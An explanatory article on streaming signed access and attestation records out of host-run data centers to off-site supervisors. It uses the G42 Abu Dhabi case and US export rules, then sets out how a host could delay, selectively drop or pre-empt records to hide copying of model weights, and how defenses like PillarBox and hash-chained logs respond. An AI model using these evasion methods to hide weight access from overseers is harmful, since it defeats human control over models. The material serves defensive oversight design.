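# Streaming Access and Attestation Records Out of a Host-Controlled Data Center, and What Missing Records Show

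## The parties, the records and the route they travel

Off-site record streaming is a security arrangement in which devices inside a facility continuously send signed records to a server that the facility's operator cannot access. Companies have long used it against intruders, because an intruder who takes over a machine and wipes its logs cannot erase the copies already sent. The arrangement is harder to run when it monitors the operator itself, as when an AI developer places a model in a foreign data center, or when a government lets advanced chips go abroad on the understanding that only certain people will use them.

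The *host* is the company or state that runs the building and controls every ordinary network link out of it. The *supervisor* is the developer or government that receives the records and must judge them. One site can have several supervisors with different concerns. The developer mostly cares about the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training produces and that need only fairly standard software to run as the model. The exporting government may care more about the chips, and about whether someone it has barred from buying them is renting time on them instead.

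Both worries concern acts that leave little physical trace. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies them can run the model on other chips and train away any restraints the developer put in. Copying leaves the original in place and unchanged, so the evidence of a theft is a log entry, if anyone kept the log.

### Why a log inside the building is not enough

An ordinary log is a text file on the server where the events happen. Anyone with administrator rights on that server can delete a line from it, and at the host's site the administrators work for the host.

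If a tamper-resistant device signs each log entry, administrators can no longer rewrite an entry unnoticed, but they can still lose it through a disk failure or an outdated backup. A supervisor who can read the log only by visiting also learns of events late, and a six-week wait for an inspector's visa can add to the delay. With quarterly visits, if someone copies the weights the day after an inspection, the supervisor won't see the record for about three months, and by then the weights could be anywhere.

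Once a streamed record reaches the *collector*, the supervisor's server outside the host's reach, nothing the host does in its own data center can remove it. Anyone who wants to suppress a record has to act before it leaves, which means within seconds. This makes suppression harder for a rogue employee who tries to hide their actions afterwards, and for managers who discover a breach and want to conceal it. It is less of an obstacle for a host that planned the copying in advance, since that host can also plan how to deal with the records.

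### One record, from event to collector

Suppose a data center, an invented one that will serve for all the arithmetic from here on. It holds the weights of one model and sends 1,200 numbered records an hour to a collector on another continent. Besides these it sends one *heartbeat* a minute, a signed message that goes out whether or not anything has happened. That makes 20 records a minute, or one every three seconds on average, and over a full day 28,800 records and 1,440 heartbeats. (Real access events come in bursts. Even spacing just keeps the sums easy.)

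A *record* is one signed entry in the stream. Suppose the numbering starts from zero at midnight on the first day. At 14:07:30 on the eleventh day, an engineer's account sends a server a request to load the weights into memory. The stream has used 288,000 numbers over the ten full days, 16,800 in the fourteen hours since midnight, and 150 in the last seven and a half minutes, so this request becomes record 304,950.

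The *source* is the device inside the facility that creates, numbers and signs records. For each request, it records the number, the time, the account, the file, and whether the server granted the request. It then computes a *hash* of these details. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same input always gives the same output, changing one character gives a completely different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. The hash therefore works as a fingerprint of the record. The source can also write the hash of record 304,949 into record 304,950, and so on, which links each record to the one before it.

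The source then computes a *signature* from the hash and a private key, which is supposed never to leave the device. The supervisor has the matching public key on file. The checking procedure takes the record, the signature and the public key, and returns yes or no. Without the private key, the host cannot produce a signature that passes, so it can neither change "granted" to "denied" in record 304,950 nor make up a substitute for it.

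The source then usually *encrypts* the record, scrambling it so that only the holder of the collector's key can recover it. The host can still see that a packet left at 14:07:30, how large it was and where it went. A supervisor can do without encryption more easily than without signatures. The host may have good reasons to object to encryption, because an unreadable stream leaving the building could carry its customers' secrets, and the host would have only the supervisor's word that it doesn't. Signed records in plain text avoid this problem, but they let the host read which event each one describes.

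The packet passes through the switch in the rack, the building's internal network and the gateway to the outside, all of which the host runs. It then crosses a telecom carrier's network and probably an undersea cable. On an undisturbed line the trip takes well under a second. At the far end the collector decrypts the packet, checks the signature, records the packet's number and arrival time, and stores it. The host can decline to forward the packet on the part of the route it runs, and none of the cryptography described above prevents that.

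### What makes the source believable

A valid signature shows which key signed a record, but not whether the device holding the key runs software that produces accurate records. If the host could load its own program onto the source, that program might number and sign an unbroken sequence of records showing that nobody ever accessed the weights, even if someone had.

*Trusted hardware* is the usual answer: a chip, or a walled-off part of one, whose maker built it so that even the owner of the machine cannot read its keys or quietly change what it runs. The manufacturer puts a private key into the chip and signs a certificate for the matching public key. When the device starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing over control, and a protected register accumulates the results. If *r* is the value in the register and *m* is the hash of the layer about to run, the update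 is

r_new = H(r_old ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means writing one string after the other. A hash does not run backwards, so the only practical way to arrive at the value that the approved software produces is to load the approved software, in the approved order.

An *attestation report* is a statement, signed by the hardware, about which device it is and what software it is running. The collector requests one by sending the device a random number it has never used before. The device signs that number and its register value, then sends both back. The collector checks that the certificate leads back to the manufacturer, that the signature is valid, and that the register value matches the one the supervisor worked out beforehand from the approved software. It also checks that the random number is the one it just sent, which establishes *freshness*, meaning that the report is recent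 and not a replay of an old one.

A passing report gives a supervisor only limited assurance. It identifies the software but does not show that the software is free of bugs. The register may describe what the device loaded weeks ago, and a later attack may not have changed it. A genuine device in another building produces equally genuine reports, so attestation alone does not establish where the device is. A chip that resists attacks over the network may not resist a state laboratory that has physical possession of it. The source also records only what reaches it, so if it copies a server's own access log, it will lack whatever the server leaves out. Who built, installed and services the source therefore matters about as much as the mathematics behind the report.

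### G42 and the Common Operating Picture

The United Arab Emirates is the closest real case with a public record, though much of that record consists of announcements. The host is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) noted that its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. It is therefore hard to separate the company from the state as host. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, G42 and US technology companies are building a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 500 megawatts due in 2026. The ambassador confirmed in May 2026 that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived.

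The security promises go back to May 2025, when the two governments agreed on a framework that protects critical technologies through "a set of joint commitments", according to the US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. An entry from the same month in UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives* already called the security regime around the chips the "Regulated Technology Environment". G42 says this includes physical and logical access controls, staff screening, segregation of systems, and continuous monitoring and logging, in line with a US government catalog of security controls. Semafor reported that G42 bought hardware only from Western makers, keeps the computing network physically apart from the cameras and the cooling, and does not let Chinese nationals work at the sites. It also reported that wide-ranging telemetry lets G42 spot anomalies in real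 time, including swings in computing load that might mean a customer is training a very large model.

The host does all of that monitoring. It may be excellent, but the log stays inside the host's building, so a supervisor who doesn't trust the host can't rely on it alone.

The Common Operating Picture is G42's proposal for letting outsiders monitor US-origin AI chips. On 23 February 2026 G42 announced its "intent to develop and implement" an assurance framework centered on it, and promised "continuous, verifiable visibility" into the chips' location, control and authorized use. The company also intends to track computing use by cryptographic means, down to what it calls the token level. It is unclear whether "token" here means a fragment of text, as it does in language models, or a credential that lets a user in, as it can in computer security. One record per fragment of text would produce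 far more than the invented site's 1,200 records an hour, while one record per credential might produce a similar number. The announcement does not mention model weights, which suggests that the design addresses the exporting government's concerns more than a developer's.

The next day Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Combs reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* that Helberg described a pilot for a potential model "on a voluntary basis", with cryptographic tracking and verification of end users. Helberg said the system could give American policymakers "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was using G42's clusters improperly. That was an ambitious claim, since G42 had said only a day earlier that it meant to build the system.

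Officials of both countries met in Washington on 26 March, and the State Department issued a statement in cooler language on 6 April. Bloomberg Law's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quoted it as saying that G42 and its US partners "are exploring" a common operating picture as an additional mechanism, while the Regulated Technology Environment was "already operational". The US side tied continued access to chips to "demonstrable security compliance". The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026) reported that the Emirati officials wanted closer alignment with US technology and standards "while preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making". A collector in the United States holding records that the host cannot recall would at least be in tension with that aim.

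The embassy's page, which dates from July 2026 or later because it mentions an event that month, says G42 "is piloting" the system. The public wording therefore moved from intending in February to exploring in the spring and piloting by the summer or later. The embassy also describes the tracking of every token and workload in the present tense, as though it were complete. But it has a stake in how this sounds, and it gives neither the number of chips in the pilot nor a start date. A cautious reading is that the Regulated Technology Environment is running and some form of the Common Operating Picture is on trial, but the trial's coverage is unknown.

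### Whether US law requires a stream

Helberg called the scheme voluntary. How voluntary it is depends partly on the export rule of 10 July 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, used the rule to make the UAE's government agencies, eight US technology companies, G42 and G42's cloud business Core42 eligible to receive advanced AI chips without a license, while everyone else in the UAE still needs one.

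The rule sets no condition on log streaming and mentions neither the Regulated Technology Environment nor the Common Operating Picture. The older restrictions on dangerous end uses and end users still apply, the Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an export control officer in the UAE, and it will look at the "compliance capabilities and track record" of UAE companies that apply to join the list. None of these general safeguards requires G42 to send records to anyone. The bureau can write technical conditions into a rule, as it did that January when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced customer screening and third-party testing for certain chips bound for China. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States had received in return for relaxing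 its controls.

The joint commitments of 2025 could contain a streaming duty, and so could the agreement that G42 and Microsoft announced in 2024, which according to the embassy sets binding standards on cybersecurity and export controls. Any such duty rests on something other than the July rule, so an outsider cannot use that rule to work out what consequences G42 would face if the stream broke.

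Under the July rule, the authorization for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the bureau gives notice otherwise. The preamble says that if the two "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply for approval to keep their status. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM in November 2026 that they had never seen such language and could not tell whether incorporating in a US state would be enough or whether a US company would have to buy a majority. Commerce did not reply to the outlet, and G42 declined to go into specifics. The answer would also affect the records, since US law enforcement with a warrant can reach a US company's data wherever it is stored, and G42 sells "sovereign" computing to governments that want to avoid this. The deadline gives Washington some leverage, but only over future deliveries, because chips already installed would keep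 working after the authorization expired.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as closing a loophole, the renting of restricted chips through data centers in third countries. Exporters now need a license if they know that their chips are going to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. To show that they do not know this, they must obtain information about the data center's checks on its own customers. If the data center cannot or will not supply enough,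 the bureau will presume that the exporter knew, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the gap more mildly, as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. On either reading, a host's failure to provide information now has a legal consequence, but it falls on the exporter, and the information is customer paperwork rather than a live feed. The rule also removed model weights from the list of controlled items, so a developer who wants records of who accesses its weights will have to get them by contract.

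Less information is available on Saudi Arabia. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that the chip deals of May 2025 with both Gulf states included "strict security and reporting requirements" for a select group of end users. That could mean anything from a quarterly spreadsheet to a record every three seconds. The same article mentions a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, that would make the bureau require location tracking for exported chips. The Common Operating Picture is supposed to show location, among other things, and the bill would make at least that part mandatory instead of voluntary.

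### Who runs the sensors, the links and the collector

Most of the facts about the Abu Dhabi system that would be useful to a supervisor have not been published. The sensors are the easiest to guess at. The telemetry that Semafor described in 2025 serves G42's own staff, and the natural way to build a Common Operating Picture would be to feed it from the same instruments. If G42 does that, it installs and maintains the source of the records, and whether a supervisor can trust them depends on whether US partners can attest the source's software and who holds the list of approved hashes. G42's announcement does not cover these points. It does not describe the links either, so the default assumption has to be that records leave over G42's network like any other traffic.

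G42's and the embassy's statements don't establish who would run the collector or where it would be. G42 promises "structured engagement channels with relevant regulatory authorities", and the embassy promises visibility for "US partners", who might be Commerce Department officials or Microsoft engineers. Visibility could mean that a machine in Virginia receives signed records and keeps them beyond G42's reach. It could also mean that US partners view a web page served from G42's own racks, where G42 controls what is displayed and can change it at any time.

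## What a host can do to records in transit

If records leave over the host's own network, the host's engineers control each packet until a carrier takes it over. They can observe, delay, reorder, duplicate or drop packets, or unplug the line. Designers of secure logging systems usually plan for an opponent with several of these powers. *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017), a design for protecting logs on small devices, assumes a network adversary who tries to alter, forge, replay or observe entries on their way to the verifier and may also impersonate either end. Such attacks are easier for a host than for an intruder, because the host owns the switches and can experiment with them for years.

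### Watching, delaying, reordering and replaying

The host can observe records without leaving a trace at the collector, because most network switches can copy all passing traffic to another machine while still forwarding the originals. Even if the records are encrypted, the host can easily identify the heartbeats, since one is sent every sixty seconds. Observation does the supervisor no direct harm, but the host learns from it which packets to interfere with later.

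The gateway can delay record 304,950, the request to load the weights at 14:07:30, by holding the packet in a queue until 14:37:30. The collector then receives a valid record half an hour after its timestamp. This may be too late for the supervisor to stop the weights from being copied, since a one-terabyte file takes a little over 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second line.

Comparing timestamps with arrival times only works if the source's clock is right. Many devices get the time from a server over the network, and a host that answers those requests itself could set the clock half an hour fast. If it then held every packet for half an hour, the timestamps and arrival times would agree. The collector can catch this by sending a fresh random number and requiring the source to sign it together with its clock reading. If the answer comes back promptly, the reading will be half an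 hour ahead of the collector's clock, and if the host holds the answer back, the collector can measure the delay on its own clock.

Reordering gains the host little. If record 304,951 arrives before 304,950, the collector sorts them by number, and the hashes that link each record to the one before confirm the order. Packets also arrive out of order in normal internet traffic. Reordering is mainly useful in combination with delay. The host can hold back one record while sending the rest, which leaves the collector with a brief gap in the sequence until that record arrives.

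A replayed record carries a number that the collector already has, so the collector discards it as a duplicate. Messages that are the same every time could be replayed without detection. If heartbeats contained only the words "all well" and a signature, the host could save an hour of them, cut the real stream, and play the old ones back in its place. Including a number and a time in each heartbeat prevents this, and the random number in each attestation request prevents the host from reusing old attestation replies.

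### Dropping records and cutting the link

When the host discards a record, there is no sign of the loss at the collector until the next record arrives with a number one higher than expected. The supervisor then knows that a record is missing, but not what it contained. How easily the host can discard records depends on the transport protocol. Shepherd and colleagues describe two common arrangements for log messages. The older one uses UDP, which sends each packet once and never checks whether it arrived. The other uses TCP, with encryption on top.

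TCP resends a packet until the other end acknowledges it, so a host that wants to drop one record has to discard every repeat as well. TCP also passes data to the receiving program strictly in order, so dropping one record holds up all the later records on that connection.

The host can drop a record and forge the acknowledgement for it, because TCP acknowledgements carry no signature. The source then marks the record as delivered and deletes it from its queue. The collector waits for the missing bytes and eventually closes the connection, and the source opens a new one and continues with the next record. To prevent this, the collector's own software has to sign its acknowledgements, and the source has to keep each record until it receives a valid signed acknowledgement.

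Cutting the link stops both records and heartbeats. The collector receives nothing, just as it would if the cable were cut by accident or the building lost power. The newest records may be lost in transit, which is called *tail loss*. No later record arrives to show the gap, so the collector can detect it only when an expected message misses its deadline.

### What stays out of the host's reach

None of these powers lets the host read an encrypted record, or forge or alter one unnoticed. If the host flips a few bits in a packet, the signature check fails. A supervisor should probably take such a failure more seriously than a missing record. Networks lose packets every day, but checksums along the route catch nearly all packets damaged by noise, so a packet that arrives apparently intact and fails its signature check needs an explanation.

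All of this depends on the host not having the signing key. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023), which describes a logging scheme for large numbers of smart devices, lists the typical assumptions that an attacker cannot forge signatures, find two inputs with the same hash, or break into the encrypted connection from outside. A host that had the signing key could discard record 304,950, write a harmless one with the same number, and re-sign everything after it. The collector would receive an unbroken stream, with nothing in it to prompt an investigation. The host could get the key by physically attacking the device, and Shepherd and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the scope of their design.

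Reading the records requires a different key, which the collector holds and never keeps in the data center. The source must check that it is talking to the real collector, or the host could set up a server that poses as the collector and receives all the records.

### Picking out the record that matters

A host that wants to hide an event would rather not block the whole stream, because that is conspicuous. It can instead use *selective dropping*, which means blocking some records while letting the others through. One missing record out of a day's 28,800 is about 0.003 percent, and an ordinary internet link can easily lose a larger share of its packets by accident. To do this well, the host has to know which packet reports the event, and encryption hides less of this information than one might expect.

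Common encryption methods leave the length of a message almost unchanged, so a packet's size alone can narrow down what kind of message it holds. A heartbeat needs only a number, a time and a signature, while an attestation report with its certificates can be several thousand bytes long. An access record falls in between, depending on the length of the account name and file name. Koisser and Sadeghi found average log sizes of 200, 800, 1,024 and 1,500 bytes in the documentation of four products.

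Timing is usually the better clue to which record a packet carries. If the source sends each record as soon as the event happens, a packet that leaves a few milliseconds after a request at 14:07:30 almost certainly carries the record of that request. If the supervisor has urgent alerts sent to a separate server, the destination also helps the host identify them.

The host can also run experiments without breaking any rule. For example, it could ask an engineer to make fifty legitimate requests to load the weights, watch what leaves the building each time, and find that a 912-byte packet always follows within ten milliseconds. On the day of the theft, it could then tell its gateway to discard the next packet that matches.

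### Fixed sizes on a fixed schedule

The remedy is to make the traffic look the same whatever happens. The source sends one fixed-size message every second. It pads each record to that size and sends it in the next free message. When there is no record to send, the message contains filler, which after encryption looks like a record to anyone without the key.

For the invented site, a message of 2,048 bytes leaves room for a 1,500-byte record, its signature and the overhead of encryption. There are 3,600 slots an hour for 1,200 records and 60 heartbeats, so about two thirds of the messages are filler. The stream takes up

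2,048 bytes × 8 bits × 1 per second = 16,384 bits per second,

which is about a quarter of a traditional digital phone call, plus a few percent for addressing. Over a day it comes to 177 megabytes. The records alone would come to between 6 megabytes at 200 bytes each and 43 megabytes at 1,500. Padding multiplies the traffic by somewhere between four and thirty, and the result is still tiny for a building that moves terabytes.

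Bursts of requests need more bandwidth. If a hundred requests arrive at once, one slot a second takes more than two and a half minutes to clear the queue, because ordinary records keep arriving too. The host could disconnect the line in that time, while the important record is still waiting. Ten slots a second would clear the same queue in about ten seconds and use 164 kilobits per second.

G42's announcement mentions "token level" tracking. If that means a record for every fragment of text, a cluster producing a million fragments a second would need 16 gigabits per second to send full-size messages. Sending only hashes would cut this to about 256 megabits per second. Devices in Koisser and Sadeghi's scheme similarly send a timestamp and a hash for each entry. The collector then has only the hashes, and the readable records stay with the host.

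Sending messages on a fixed schedule hides the time of an event only from an observer who has to infer it from the traffic. The host often knows the time already, because one of its own people made the request or because it can watch the servers that pass events to the source. If the event took place at 14:07:30, the host can discard the next few messages after that time, whatever they look like.

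The source can counter this by holding each record for a random time, say up to ten minutes. The record about the weights could then be in any of 600 messages. A host that discards 60 of them has a one-in-ten chance of removing the record, and leaves 60 gaps for the collector to find. To be certain of removing it, the host has to discard all 600, so the collector receives nothing for ten minutes. However, the delay means the supervisor learns of every event up to ten minutes late, and a host that cuts the link in the meantime still stops the record.

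### PillarBox

Sending each record many times avoids the need to wait. Corporate security researchers found this while working on a related problem, in which software on an office computer notices something suspicious and sends an alert to a central server, and an intruder who has just taken over the computer wants to block the alert. *PillarBox* (Bowers, Hart and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that carries such alerts to the server.

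The first version of the paper, *Securing the Data in Big Data Security Analytics* (2013), assumes an attacker who controls the network and also compromises the machine that generates the messages. Bowers and colleagues set two goals. *Integrity* means the attacker cannot tamper with an alert or suppress it undetected. *Stealth*, which is optional, means the attacker cannot tell whether the machine has raised an alert.

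At the start, the machine and the server share a secret key. When the software raises an alert, PillarBox immediately encrypts it and adds an authentication code, which does the work of a signature between two parties that share a secret. It places the result in a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory, and then replaces the key. In its simplest form the replacement is

k_new = H(k_old)

where H is a hash function, and the machine erases the old key. Cryptographers call this *forward security*. An intruder who gains control a moment later finds only the new key. Since a hash does not run backwards, he cannot work out the old one, and without it he can neither read the alert in the buffer nor swap it for a harmless one. The server has the starting key and can compute the whole series.

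PillarBox stores alerts in a fixed-size buffer. It sends the whole buffer at regular intervals and encrypts it afresh each time, so someone watching the line sees the same amount of data leave whether the buffer holds ten alerts or none. Each alert goes out with every transmission until newer alerts overwrite it, so an intruder can't suppress it by blocking just one transmission. The intruder can still wipe the buffer or block the network entirely, but then the server receives a buffer that fails its checks or receives nothing, and someone can inspect the machine.

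The hardest case is an alert about the break-in itself, because PillarBox has to secure the alert before the intruder is in full control. Bowers and colleagues tested such alerts and reported that the tool could protect them against suppression, tampering and discovery. They found minimal overhead, using data from a large enterprise and measurements on the machines themselves. Shepherd and colleagues' results also suggest that the cryptography takes little computation. On an off-the-shelf development board, EmLog protected between 430 and 625 entries a second, far more than the invented site's one record every three seconds, though the protected logs took up five times as much storage as ordinary ones.

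To apply the same idea at that site, the source could keep the last 1,200 records, about an hour's worth, and send the whole set every minute. Each transmission would be 1,200 × 2,048 bytes, or about 2.5 megabytes. To suppress the record about the weights, the host would have to block roughly sixty transmissions in a row, and knowing the exact time of the request would no longer help it.

| Way of sending | Average rate | Per day | What the host must block to be sure of hiding one event |
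|---|---|---|---|
| Each record at once, 1,500 bytes | 4 kbit/s | 43 MB | One packet, which it can probably identify |
| One 2,048-byte message a second, random wait of up to ten minutes | 16 kbit/s | 177 MB | Ten minutes of messages |
| Last 1,200 records, resent every minute | 328 kbit/s | 3.5 GB | About an hour of transmissions |

The host could instead try to overwrite the record of the theft while it is still in the source's buffer. If its staff made 1,200 harmless requests within a minute of the theft, the new records might replace that record before the source had sent it even once. The collector would then receive a buffer full of harmless requests and see a jump in the numbering. A larger buffer makes this harder, as does a rule that the source never overwrites a record it has not yet sent.

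Stealth is harder to apply here than the buffer, because a supervisor has probably negotiated with the host over what the source records, while a company can keep its alert rules secret from an intruder. If the host objects to encryption and both sides agree on plain text, padding and filler no longer hide anything. Sending each record repeatedly still helps, since the host must block every copy.

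One possible compromise is to encrypt each day's records under a separate key and give the host that key a month later. The host could then check which records had left its building, but too late to drop any of them. The daily keys would have to be independent, because in a chain like PillarBox's, anyone who holds one key can compute all the later ones.

### Events that never become records

All these defenses protect a record only after the source has numbered and signed it. A host can avoid them without interfering with the network by keeping an event from reaching the source. Koisser and Sadeghi write that remote logging services "cannot detect attacks, in which logs are suppressed before they are sent". Their example is an attacker who selectively blocks communication from a compromised device. Numbering would expose the blocking if the device had already numbered the entries. But an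 event that never received a number leaves no gap in the sequence, so off-site streaming alone cannot reveal that it is missing.

Suppose the invented site has forty servers, each of which reports its access events to the source over a cable. At 14:00 a technician unplugs the cable from server 14. At 14:07:30 someone loads the weights on that server and starts copying them, and at 14:20 the technician plugs the cable back in. The source receives no record of the request, so it gives number 304,950 to the next event from another server. All the signatures are valid, the numbering has no gap, and the heartbeats continue without interruption.

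The only trace of the missing records is that fewer arrive than usual. The site normally produces 400 records in twenty minutes, ten of them from server 14. If events came at random, the total would vary by about 20 (the square root of 400) between periods, so a shortfall of ten would not stand out. Counting each server separately would help, though a server that is often idle could send nothing for twenty minutes even when nothing is wrong.

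The supervisor can have the source check every few seconds that each server is still connected and write a signed record when one does not respond, so that unplugging a server is itself recorded. The host then has to use a different method, such as leaving the cable in place and changing the software on server 14 so that it responds to the checks but omits only the line about the weights.

EmLog has the same weak point, because the ordinary operating system collects log entries before passing them to the protected part of the chip, which secures them. Shepherd and colleagues do not try to protect entries that the ordinary system produces after an attacker has taken it over, because the attacker can write directly to the memory where new entries wait. They also criticize earlier designs that protected logs only after they reached a server, since an attacker could tamper with them before then.

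Other researchers have tried to shorten the time during which an entry is unprotected. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) discuss systems that resist *race-condition attacks*, in which an intruder changes or deletes an entry before the logging system has secured it. One of these systems, KennyLoggings, computes a separate integrity tag for each entry. This helps against an outsider who breaks in and must act faster than the logging software. A host that administers the server doesn't need to act that quickly, because it can change what the server logs a day in advance.

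An event is harder to hide when a second device also reports it. In Koisser and Sadeghi's scheme, when two devices interact, one can obtain a receipt showing that the other's log entry reached a trusted third party. At the invented site, the storage system that hands over the weights and the server that loads them could each report the transfer. Unplugging server 14 would then leave only one side of the transfer reported. To hide the transfer, the host would have to stop both devices from reporting, which it could still do because it runs both.

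Attesting the software on all forty servers would make it harder for the host to leave lines out of their logs. The host could still take a backup disk to another room and copy it on a machine that sends out no records. The supervisor can guard against that by keeping the weights encrypted on every disk and releasing the key only to servers that pass attestation.

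## What counts as a gap

A *gap* is a record that was due at the collector by a stated time and is not there. The supervisor can lack information even when there is no gap. For example, if someone copies a backup disk on a machine that sends out no records, the collector may still hold every record it was supposed to receive. Before anyone can identify a gap, the supervisor has to decide which events require a record, how soon that record must arrive, and at which collector.

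Suppose the supervisor of the invented site requires every record to reach the developer's collector within 60 seconds of the event. Record 304,950, the request to load the weights at 14:07:30, is then due by 14:08:30. At 14:08:00 the record may still be in transit, so its absence is not yet a gap, but at 14:08:31 it is. If the record reaches the collector at 14:37:30, the gap closes and the record is late instead of missing.

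If nobody touches the weights between 03:00 and 03:20, no access records arrive and none were due. That is a quiet period, not a gap. (Twenty heartbeats were still due in that time.)

A record that the source never created is harder to classify. If the rules require a record for every request, one was due as soon as someone made the request, so its absence is a gap by the definition above. But the record was never assigned a number, so the collector can detect the gap only by learning of the request in some other way.

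When a site has several supervisors, whether a missing record counts as a gap depends on which collector was supposed to receive it. If access records go to the developer and attestation reports go to the exporting government, a missing access record is a gap only at the developer's collector, because the government's collector would not have received it anyway.

### A missing record in the middle of a stream

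For example, a source starts a stream and creates one record every three seconds. Each record contains its own number and the hash of the record before it. The host drops records 5 and 6 and forwards the rest.

| Record | Created | Hash it contains | At the collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12:00:12 | Hash of record 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 12:00:15 | Hash of record 4 | No |
| 6 | 12:00:18 | Hash of record 5 | No |
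| 7 | 12:00:21 | Hash of record 6 | Yes |
| 8 | 12:00:24 | Hash of record 7 | Yes |

The jump from 4 to 7 means that records 5 and 6 are missing. The host cannot hide the jump by renumbering record 7 as 5, because the source's signature covers the number. The source must have created the missing records between 12:00:12 and 12:00:21, so under the 60-second rule both are overdue by 12:01:21 at the latest.

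The hashes provide a second check. The collector hashes record 4, compares the result with the hash inside record 7, and finds that they differ. The mismatch alone would show that something is missing between the two records, but not how much.

If records 5 and 6 turn up later, the collector can use the hashes to check that they are the originals. It hashes record 6 and compares the result with the value in record 7, then hashes record 5 and compares the result with the value in record 6. Both must match. The check works even if the host has since extracted the signing key. The host could then sign a rewritten record 6, but its hash would not match the one in record 7, which the collector already holds.

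RFC 5848, *Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010), is an Internet Engineering Task Force standard that provides a version of this for syslog, a common format for log messages. It leaves the ordinary messages unchanged and adds *signature blocks*, separate signed messages that each list the hashes of up to 99 earlier messages. Each block also gives the number of the first message it covers, how many messages it covers, and how many blocks came before it.

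For the stream above, one block could list the hashes of messages 1 to 8. The collector would match six of them to messages it holds and keep the other two hashes in a queue until messages 5 and 6 arrive. A distant collector can therefore use the block to tell which messages in a signed range are missing, and to verify them if they arrive later.

One signature can cover many messages, but the collector cannot verify a message until its signature block arrives. Kelsey and colleagues suggest a maximum wait of 30 seconds for users who need quick verification and five minutes for those who don't. At the invented site, a block sent every 30 seconds would cover ten records. If the network lost that block, all ten would stay unverified, so the standard lets the source send each block several times.

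A collector can detect gaps this way only if it is supposed to receive every message in the range. Kelsey and colleagues point out that a collector may receive the signatures for all messages but only some of the messages themselves. It then cannot tell a lost message from one meant for another collector. Their solution is to group messages by destination and number each group separately. A site that reports to both a developer and a government would need two such groups.

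### Why the end of a stream is different

Suppose the host forwards records 1 to 6, drops 7 and 8, and cuts the link. The numbers at the collector run from 1 to 6 without a break, and every hash matches. The collector would hold the same six records if the source had created only six. Each check compares a record with the one before it, so the checks can't detect records missing from the end of the chain.

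If the link drops after record 6 and the next record to arrive is 9, the collector can see that 7 and 8 are missing. To detect the loss sooner, it needs a message due at a known time, such as a heartbeat containing the latest record number.

The end of a log can also disappear while the records are still on site. During an outage, the source stores new records until it can send them, and an attacker who breaks in then may try to rewrite or delete them. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method of protecting entries that a machine wrote before an attacker captured it. The method takes little computation, and it prevents the attacker from reading those entries, or from changing or destroying them without detection. PillarBox later used the same forward security for its alerts.

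The conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), sets out the steps. The logging machine and a trusted server start with a shared secret key, A₀. Leaving out the encryption of the entries, the machine does the following for entry *j*:

Y_j = H(Y_{j−1} ‖ entry_j)

Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j)

A_{j+1} = H(A_j)

The first line links the entry to all earlier ones. The second computes an authentication code that only someone with the key A_j can produce. The third replaces the key, so an intruder who takes over after entry 8 finds only A₉ and cannot write a different entry 5 that passes the check.

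An intruder can still delete entries, since no cryptography can prevent that. Schneier and Kelsey note that preventing deletion requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a paper printout. Their scheme guarantees only that the server will detect a deletion once the machine next manages to contact it. It doesn't protect entries written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine logs.

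A remote collector that receives such a log can therefore be confident in the entries written before any break-in, but it gains no such assurance if the host had the key from the first day. Schneier and Kelsey assume a normally honest machine that an attacker might capture at some point. That assumption is reasonable for a tamper-resistant source but not for an ordinary server run by the host.

They also remark that the problem disappears if a fast, reliable connection is always available, since the machine can then send each entry to the server at once. The invented site's connection is fast enough for the supervisor, but it isn't reliable because the host controls the line. Forward security matters there for the records that accumulate on site while the line is down.

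### The truncation attack

In a *truncation attack*, an intruder deletes an unbroken run of entries from the end of a log. This is an obvious attack because the newest entries describe the break-in. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, argued that Schneier and Kelsey's scheme doesn't stop it. Entry 6 has its own valid code, so an intruder who arrives after entry 8 can delete 7 and 8 and present a log of six entries. The server will detect this only if it knows how many entries there should be.

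This is compatible with the guarantee that the server will detect deletions. The intruder lacks the key A₇, so he cannot write a new entry 7 or the closing entry that the machine writes when it properly ends a log. The shortened log can therefore never grow or close, and the server will eventually detect this, but only if it has information that another entry is due.

Ma and Tsudik propose a single running tag for the whole log. In the simplest version, the machine computes

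μ_i = H(μ_{i−1} ‖ MAC(A_i, entry_i))

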